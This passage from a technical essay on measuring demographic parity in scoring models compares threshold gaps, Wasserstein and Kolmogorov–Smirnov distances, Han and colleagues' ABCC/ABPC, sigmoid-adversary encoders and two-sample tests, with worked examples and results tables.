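Equal selection rates improve the quality of the people selected, and Emelianov and colleagues proved that this always happens in their model. An employer who knows the noise levels can do better still by shrinking each estimate towards the mean, more strongly for the noisier group. The scores then have variances of 0.8 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, so group 0 now has the advantage. The difference in spread has reversed, although the candidates and the information about them are the same. The direction of that difference also matters less than how selective the employer is. If the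 employer selects more than half of all candidates, the group with the wider spread has the lower selection rate under either set of scores.

In *Standardized Tests and Affirmative Action* (2021), Nikhil Garg, Hannah Li and Faidra Monachou examined university admissions where schools adjust for the quality of their information in this way. Dropping a test can widen disparities because schools then know less about each applicant. But if many students face barriers to taking it, dropping it can improve both academic merit and diversity because more students can apply.

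### Is equal spread a goal?

If the whole score is independent of S, its variance must be the same in every group, because identical distributions have identical variances. A variance gap well beyond sampling error is therefore enough to show that the score is not independent of S.

Few other goals require equal spread. Petrulionyte and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends jobs. Showing some demographic groups lower salaries on average may be unfair, but people differ in how much they value flexible hours, remote work or a short commute. Forcing the whole distribution of recommendations to match across groups could make them less useful to everyone. Petrulionyte and colleagues also acknowledge that their penalty does not control differences in variance or in the tails, so it is unsuitable where the whole distribution matters.

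For predicted probabilities, the variance gap is more useful as a diagnostic. If a model's scores are calibrated within a group with base rate p, the average squared error in that group is

p(1 − p) − (variance of the scores).

When two groups have the same base rate, the variance gap therefore equals the gap in average squared error. The model predicts less well for the group with the narrower spread of scores.

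Suppose half of each group repays. A model scores half of group 0 at 0.2 and half at 0.8, and it scores half of group 1 at 0.4 and half at 0.6. The score variance is 0.09 in group 0 and 0.01 in group 1. If the scores are calibrated, the average squared errors are 0.16 and 0.24. A bank with a threshold of 0.7 would approve half of group 0 and nobody in group 1, although both groups are equally likely to repay.

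The bank could equalise the variances by making its predictions for group 0 less informative. If both groups then had scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the bank would approve nobody, and group 1 would be no better off. Collecting features that predict repayment better in group 1 would widen that group's spread and let the bank identify the people in it who are likely to repay.

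## Can a single measure cover every threshold and every transformation?

A lender may not know what threshold it will use next year, and a company that sells scores may never learn its customers' thresholds. Both need a measure that covers all of them. The largest threshold gap, D, is the biggest difference in approval rates at any threshold:

D = max |F₀(t) − F₁(t)|, over all thresholds t.

Statisticians call it the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For scores between 0 and 1, the averaged threshold gap, with every threshold weighted equally, is

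A = ∫ |F₀(t) − F₁(t)| dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

On a graph of the two cumulative distribution functions, D is the greatest vertical distance between the curves and A is the area between them. Each is zero only if the curves coincide, which means the score is independent of S.

The area is also the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that people's scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. If 75% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 score above t, then at least a quarter of group 0 must cross t. Adding up the necessary crossings over all thresholds gives the area. Moving the scores without changing people's order causes no unnecessary crossings, so it achieves this minimum.

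In example A, the scores −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 become −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Everyone moves by 1, so the distance is 1. The area is the same, because the threshold gaps of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 each cover an interval of length 1. (The scale is three units long here, so the average gap over thresholds is a third of the area.)

| Scores | Mean gap | Area, A | Largest threshold gap, D |
|---|---|---|---|
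| The bank's eight applicants | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Example A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Example B | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Everyone at 0.49 in one group and 0.51 in the other | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

### What a small value guarantees

Every φ-fairness level is a weighted total of approval-rate differences, where the weight at each threshold is the slope of φ there. If the slope is never steeper than L, up or down, the level is at most L × A. The area A therefore limits the mean gap and the hinge gap, since L is 1 for both. If φ never falls and rises by R in total, the level is at most R × D. The largest threshold gap D therefore limits the selection-rate gap at every threshold and the gap under any sigmoid.

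The area A also limits the variance gap, although no fixed φ produces that gap. Let c be the midpoint between the two groups' means. Both means are equally far from c, so the difference between the groups' averages of (w − c)² equals the difference between their variances. For scores between 0 and 1, the slope of (w − c)² is never steeper than 2, so the variance gap is at most 2A.

On that scale the area can't exceed D, because an average can't exceed the maximum. A small D therefore guarantees a small area, but the last row of the table shows that the reverse is false. The reverse does hold, weakly, if one group's scores are spread out. Suppose the density of that group's scores never exceeds M. Moving the threshold away from the point of the largest gap, in the right direction, then closes the gap no faster than M per unit of score. The area between the curves must contain a triangle of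 height D and base D/M, so

A ≥ D²/(2M), or D ≤ √(2MA).

With M = 2, an area of 0.02 still allows a gap of 0.28 at some threshold. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 at every threshold, the area would have to be at most about 0.0006.

D gives a more useful guarantee for decisions, but the area (the Wasserstein distance) is more informative for prices or salaries. If an insurer charges everyone in one group $500 and everyone in the other $501, D is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is $1.

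Both measures need more data than a gap at one threshold. Suppose two groups have the same score distribution and an auditor samples 100 people from each. The measured D averages about 0.12, because it is the gap at the threshold where chance made the difference largest. That is roughly twice the average selection-rate gap of 0.056 at a single threshold with a 50% approval rate. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the measured area averages about 0.04.

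### Han and colleagues' two areas

Han and colleagues wanted to replace both the selection-rate gap and the mean gap. In one of their examples, group 0 has four people with scores of 0.4 and one with 0.9, while all six people in group 1 score 0.5. The mean gap is 0, but the area is 0.16 and the largest threshold gap is 0.8. In another, the scores are 0.35 and 0.55 in group 0 and 0.45 and 0.65 in group 1. The selection-rate gap is 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.5 at a threshold of 0.6. (The paper gives the latter as 0.67.)

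"Retiring ΔDP" sets two criteria for a good measure. It should be zero exactly when demographic parity holds for the whole score, and it should not change when someone rescales the scores. Of the paper's two proposed measures, ABCC, the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves, meets only the first criterion, while ABPC, the area between their density curves, meets both. ABPC ranges from 0 to 2. The paper calls it the total variation distance, but it is twice what that term usually means.

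The usual total variation distance is the largest difference between the groups' shares in any set of scores. That set could be "between 0.3 and 0.4 or above 0.9", but a bank with a single threshold would not approve people that way. ABPC is therefore stricter than threshold decisions require. The largest gap in selection rates at any single threshold, a measure not proposed alongside ABPC, is zero only under parity and stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores.

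Densities are also harder to estimate. An auditor can calculate ABCC directly from the scores, but ABPC requires smoothing them first, usually by replacing each score with a small bell curve. Han and colleagues show that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for ABCC and to N^(−4/5) for ABPC. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as much data for ABCC and almost six times as much for ABPC. In their simulations, ABCC had the smallest relative error, and mutual information, which measures how much the score reveals about group membership, had the largest.

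They then re-evaluated three kinds of neural network: one without a fairness method, one with a penalty on the mean gap, and one trained against an adversary that predicts a person's group from the score. The results below are averages over ten splits of the data. ACS Employment comes from the same survey as ACSIncome, and its task is to predict whether someone has a job.

| Data and attribute | Measure | No method | Mean-gap penalty | Adversary |
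|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Employment, sex | Mean gap | 0.067 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| | Area | 0.071 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| | Accuracy | 81.8% | 81.6% | 77.7% |
| ACSIncome, race | Mean gap | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| | Area | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| | Accuracy | 81.8% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| ACSIncome, sex | Mean gap | 0.080 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| | Area | 0.080 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| | Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.9% | 78.4% |

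On ACS Employment, the penalty cut the mean gap by 94% but the area by only 54%. Much of the apparent improvement came from differences at some thresholds cancelling differences at others. On ACSIncome with sex as the attribute, the two measures stayed equal, so one group had the higher approval rate at practically every threshold. Comparing the mean gap with the area is therefore an easy way to check for cancellation.

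The adversary achieved the smallest area on all the tabular datasets, but accuracy in the table fell by three to four percentage points. On Adult, with sex as the attribute, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than the income threshold, so a model that gave everyone a negative prediction would have been almost as accurate.

Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated the conflict between fairness and accuracy. Their evidence supports this for the two methods they tested, a mean-gap penalty and an adversary, neither of which minimised the area directly. When they varied the strength of each method, the penalty kept more accuracy, while the adversary reached smaller areas.

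Some of the ABPC figures can't be right. At any threshold, the difference in approval rates is at most half of ABPC, so for scores between 0 and 1, ABPC must be at least twice ABCC. For one untreated model on the CelebA photographs, ABCC is 0.42, so ABPC should be at least 0.84, but the reported figure is 0.44. The smoothing is probably the cause, because when many scores are close to 0 or 1, part of each bell curve falls outside that range and the published code does not count it.

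Researchers have continued to use ABCC. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes it among its fairness measures, alongside demographic parity and equalized odds.

### Choosing a set of functions

A φ-fairness level compares the averages of one function. An integral probability metric takes the largest difference over a whole set of functions, V:

d_V = max |E[v | S=0] − E[v | S=1]|, over all v in V.

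(For an infinite set, the maximum may be a limit that no single function reaches.) The choice of V determines the metric. The table compares four choices of V when everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51.

| Functions in V | Metric | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from 0 to 1 at any threshold | Largest threshold gap | 1 |
| Functions with a slope between −1 and 1 | Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.02 |
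| Functions with values between 0 and 1 | Total variation distance | 1 |
| Smooth functions built from bell curves of width γ, with a limit on their size | Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.03 if γ = 1, 1.4 if γ = 0.01 |

Maximum mean discrepancy is convenient because it doesn't require a search for the function with the largest difference. The similarity of two scores is defined as k(w, w′) = exp(−(w − w′)²/γ²). The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within group 0, plus the average similarity within group 1, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. In the example, the similarity within each group is 1. With γ = 0.01, the similarity between the groups is about 0.018, so the squared discrepancy is about 1.96. The result depends on the width γ. If γ were much larger, a score difference of 0.02 would give a squared discrepancy close to 0.

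Adding functions to V can raise the metric but never lower it. With a larger set, a limit on the metric therefore gives a stronger guarantee, but a model has fewer ways to meet that limit, and chance differences in a sample are more likely to look real.

### Protecting against models that nobody has built yet

An integral probability metric can also compare encoded records, such as those that Madras and colleagues' method produces for others to use. Let z be the list of numbers representing one person, and suppose d_V between the two groups' distributions of z is at most ε.

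Kim and colleagues explain that if someone later builds a model f on the lists and the function φ(f(z)) belongs to V, the model's φ-fairness level is at most ε, because it is one of the differences that the maximum already covers.

With the Wasserstein distance, for example, V contains all functions whose slope is at most 1. If the distance is 0.02, every model with a slope of at most 1 has a mean gap and a hinge gap of at most 0.02. For a model with a slope of up to 3, both gaps are at most 0.06. The guarantee does not cover approval rates, because they are computed with a step function, whose slope has no limit.

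Madras and colleagues' adversary is a neural network, which can represent many functions, but engineers choose its size by trial and error. Kim and colleagues went the other way and used a very small set, consisting of all functions of the form

σ(θᵀz + μ),

where θᵀz is a weighted sum of the encoded values and σ is the sigmoid. Their adversary is thus a single logistic regression.

### What a single sigmoid can detect

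Every linear classifier divides the space of encoded records along a straight boundary and approves everyone on one side, called a half-space. Let H be the largest difference between the groups' shares in any half-space, which is also the largest gap in selection rates that any linear classifier can produce. The following argument shows that the sigmoid metric equals H.

Take the half-space where aᵀz > t. The function σ(k(aᵀz − t)) comes closer and closer to a step at the boundary as k grows. Some sigmoid therefore has a difference as close to H as we like, and the metric is at least H. (If many people lie exactly on the boundary, we can shift it slightly to avoid them.)

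For the other direction, the threshold identity expresses the difference for any sigmoid as a weighted average of approval-rate differences along parallel boundaries. The weights are positive and add up to 1 because the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1. Each approval-rate difference is at most H in size, so their average is too.

If the sigmoid metric is at most ε, every linear classifier on the encoded data therefore has a selection-rate gap of at most ε, whatever its weights and threshold. Kim and colleagues prove this with an unspecified constant in front of ε, but by the argument above the constant can be 1. When z is a single number, H is the largest threshold gap. In example A, σ(10t) already gave a difference of 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5.

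A small H does not rule out a large gap when the boundary is curved. If 100 people are evenly spaced around a circle, alternating between group 0 and group 1, any straight line cuts off an unbroken run of people in which the groups' numbers differ by at most one. Each group has 50 people, so H is 1/50, or 0.02. But a classifier with a winding boundary could approve everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1.

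If the difference in every half-space is exactly zero, however, the two distributions are identical, and every model has a φ-fairness level of zero for every φ. Training never achieves this exactly, so it matters how quickly the levels shrink as the metric approaches zero.

### The theorems for non-linear models

For non-linear models, Kim and colleagues limit the levels for powers of the score, φ(w) = wᵏ, but not for the indicator, so their theorems don't directly limit approval rates.

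The first theorem covers models that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate well. If d is the sigmoid metric, the level is at most a constant times d^(1/3). The exponent comes from balancing two errors. A sum of n sigmoids approximates the model to within about 1/√n. Each sigmoid can widen the gap between groups by up to about d, for a total of up to about nd. Choosing n = d^(−2/3) makes both terms equal to d^(1/3).

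The resulting limit shrinks slowly as the metric falls. Ignoring the constant, a metric of 0.001 gives a limit of 0.1, and a limit of 0.05 requires a metric of about 0.0001. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 1/3 may not be the best possible exponent. If the total weight on the sigmoids stayed limited as n grew, the second term would not grow with n and the exponent would improve to 1.

The second theorem has an exponent of 1 and covers very smooth models, whose derivatives of every order stay within set limits. These include support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, a common way of drawing curved boundaries, if a measure of the model's complexity is capped. The circle example does not contradict this theorem, because a model that alternated between approval and rejection 100 times would need very large derivatives.

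An engineer can't use either theorem to certify a particular number. The constants are unspecified, and the one in the second proof contains a factor of 2^m, where m is the number of values in each encoded record. The encoder for Adult produced 60 values, which makes this factor greater than 10¹⁸. The theorems show that lowering the metric eventually lowers the levels, but experiments are needed to find out how well this works at realistic values.

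### Results for the sigmoid method

Kim and colleagues trained the encoder with a decoder that was trained to reconstruct the original records. The encoder minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the sigmoid metric, so its output should retain information about the records while hiding the group. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its output. The baseline is Madras and colleagues' adversarial method. The table shows selection-rate gaps on test data, with accuracy in brackets. The Toxicity dataset contains Wikipedia comments that people rated for toxicity. The two Health rows are the tasks with the largest and smallest gaps among five medical conditions.

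| Task | Untreated | Adversarial baseline | Sigmoid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.135 (71.6%) | 0.027 (69.4%) | 0.017 (69.5%) |
| Toxicity | 0.042 (80.2%) | 0.021 (79.0%) | 0.013 (79.0%) |
| Health, largest gap | 0.302 (75.9%) | 0.170 (73.0%) | 0.138 (72.8%) |
| Health, smallest gap | 0.011 (73.0%) | 0.009 (72.7%) | 0.003 (72.7%) |

The sigmoid method had a smaller gap than the baseline on all five Health tasks, at nearly the same accuracy. The advantage ranged from 0.055 against the baseline's 0.103 on one condition to 0.084 against 0.091 on another. These are averages over five runs, and the paper does not give their spread, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The classifiers were also non-linear, so the half-space guarantee does not apply to them, and the results show only that the method worked for these particular models.

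A simpler adversary also has practical benefits. The baseline took about 17 to 21% longer to train than the sigmoid method. With one common optimiser, the baseline's results on Adult varied considerably with the learning rate, while the sigmoid method's results were stable. The sigmoid method also gave better and more stable results on Adult than an earlier method that limits the maximum mean discrepancy between encoded records.

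The measured metric may not support the guarantee for linear classifiers, partly because training may not find the sigmoid that separates the groups best. Kim and colleagues update the adversary only twice for each encoder update, so at any moment there may be a better sigmoid, in which case the measured value is too low.

The other obstacle is the amount of data needed. In m dimensions, a half-space can usually split m + 1 people in any way. With a sample of 61 people and 60 encoded values for each, some half-space will therefore typically contain everyone from one group and no one from the other, even if the groups have identical distributions. Controlling all half-spaces reliably takes many more people than dimensions, whereas D for a single score involves only one dimension.

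### Parity only where the thresholds are

Requiring equal distributions everywhere can reduce accuracy unnecessarily. A hospital that gives intensive monitoring to patients above a high risk score has little reason to equalise scores among low-risk patients. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, therefore require the groups' cumulative distributions to match only from a chosen score α upwards. Their measure is the largest threshold gap over thresholds of at least α. As α falls, the measure approaches D.

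The method adjusts the predictions of a finished model. It sets p, the share of each group that must score at or below α. People ranked above the share p within their own group receive the average of the scores at the same rank in each group, weighted by group size. If that average is below α, the method raises it to just above α. Everyone else keeps their own score, capped at α.

For the bank's applicants, let α be 0.5 and p be one half.

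| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | |
| Parity above 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.75 | 0.0006 |
| Parity everywhere | 0.15, 0.3, 0.6, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.3, 0.6, 0.75 | 0.0038 |

Both adjustments equalise approval rates at every threshold from 0.5 upwards, and the one that enforces parity only in that range requires a sixth of the change. But if the bank uses that smaller adjustment and later lowers its threshold to 0.3, it will approve 75% of group 0 and 50% of group 1.

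Le Nhat and colleagues prove that the expected gap above α is at most a constant divided by the square root of the size of the smallest group in the calibration data. The bound holds for any initial model and any data distribution, and the calibration data don't need recorded outcomes. The method can also select the p that changes predictions least.

The experiments used random forests to predict law students' grades, crime rates in US communities and house prices in California. Lowering α made the requirement cover more of the distribution, which increased the prediction error and reduced D over the whole range. On artificial data, the adjusted scores had a gap just below α in one group and a cluster just above it in the other. A small change in the data of someone with a score near α could move them across the threshold, as it could for people with scores near 0 in Deza and colleagues'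 models.

The adjustment also uses each person's group at prediction time. Ehyaei and colleagues instead study classifiers that leave S out, citing legal limits such as Title VII and the European rules on sensitive personal data.

### When the population changes

All the measures so far compare two groups in one population. Ehyaei and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to ask how large the selection-rate gap could become if the population shifted. They find the worst case by moving rejected people in one group across the decision boundary so that they are approved, and approved people in the other group across it so that they are rejected. They start with the people who add most to the gap for the distance they move.

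The bank's applicants show how little movement this can take. If the score is the only feature, the gap at a threshold of 0.5 is zero. Moving the score of 0.4 in group 0 to just above the threshold and the score of 0.6 in group 1 to just below it makes the gap 0.5. The total movement is about 0.2, or 0.025 per applicant.

If no one can move further than δ, the worst gap is at most

current gap + (share of people within δ of the boundary) / (share of the smaller group).

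Suppose the current gap is 0.05 and 1% of people are within δ of the boundary. The limit is 0.07 if the groups are equally large and 0.15 if one makes up a tenth of the population. Small minorities are harder to protect because each person who crosses the boundary changes their group's rate by more.

To show why a single measurement is not enough, Ehyaei and colleagues took 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from each of several datasets and recalculated common fairness measures. The values varied widely even with the same model, especially on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications. They then trained 10,000 support vector machines on HELOC samples and calculated the worst case for δ = 0.01. This worst case usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset, as a safe estimate should. The finite-sample guarantee requires δ to be at least a constant divided by √N, so an auditor with little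 data must allow for larger shifts and will get a more pessimistic figure.

### Testing for any difference at all

Another approach is to test whether the groups can be told apart from the model's output. In a classifier two-sample test, an auditor trains a second model to predict S from the first model's scores and checks its accuracy on new people. If it does better than chance could explain, the scores are not independent of S. When the groups are equally large, the highest possible accuracy is ½ plus half the total variation distance. For the bank's eight applicants, that distance is 0.5, so the highest possible accuracy is 75%.

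*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) introduced a version that evaluates the second model by AUC instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random person from group 1 above a random person from group 0, and 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Accuracy is misleading when the groups differ in size. If 90% of people are in one group, a model that always predicts that group is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

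An auditor could also compute the AUC from the raw scores without training a classifier. This amounts to the Mann–Whitney test, which is based on ranks, and it misses differences in spread. In example B, where one group has scores of −1 and 1 and the other has scores of −3 and 3, the raw scores have an AUC of 0.5. With enough data, a trained classifier could learn that scores near zero belong to group 0 and reach an AUC of 1.

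The test also works on more than one number per person. *Beyond Demographic Parity* applies it to Shapley values, which explain each prediction by dividing it among the model's features. A model might raise a group's scores through one feature and lower them through another, so that the groups' score distributions match. Every measure in this section would then be zero for the scores, but a classifier could still identify a person's group from the Shapley values.

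In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, which reprints the 2023 paper, Ferrara (2026) argues for replacing single fairness figures with hypothesis tests. Auditors increasingly examine small groups defined by several attributes at once, such as older women of one ethnicity. Fixed limits then produce false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a standard large-sample test for large groups, Bayesian inference for small ones, and a calculation of the smallest disparity detectable with the available data.

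That calculation matters because failing to find a difference in a small sample is not evidence of parity, while in a very large sample even a gap of 0.001 can be statistically significant. An auditor who reports D with a margin of error tells the lender both the size of the gap and how uncertain it is. With 10,000 people in each group, the measured cumulative curves give a 95% margin of error of about 0.02 for the difference in approval rates at every threshold at once.
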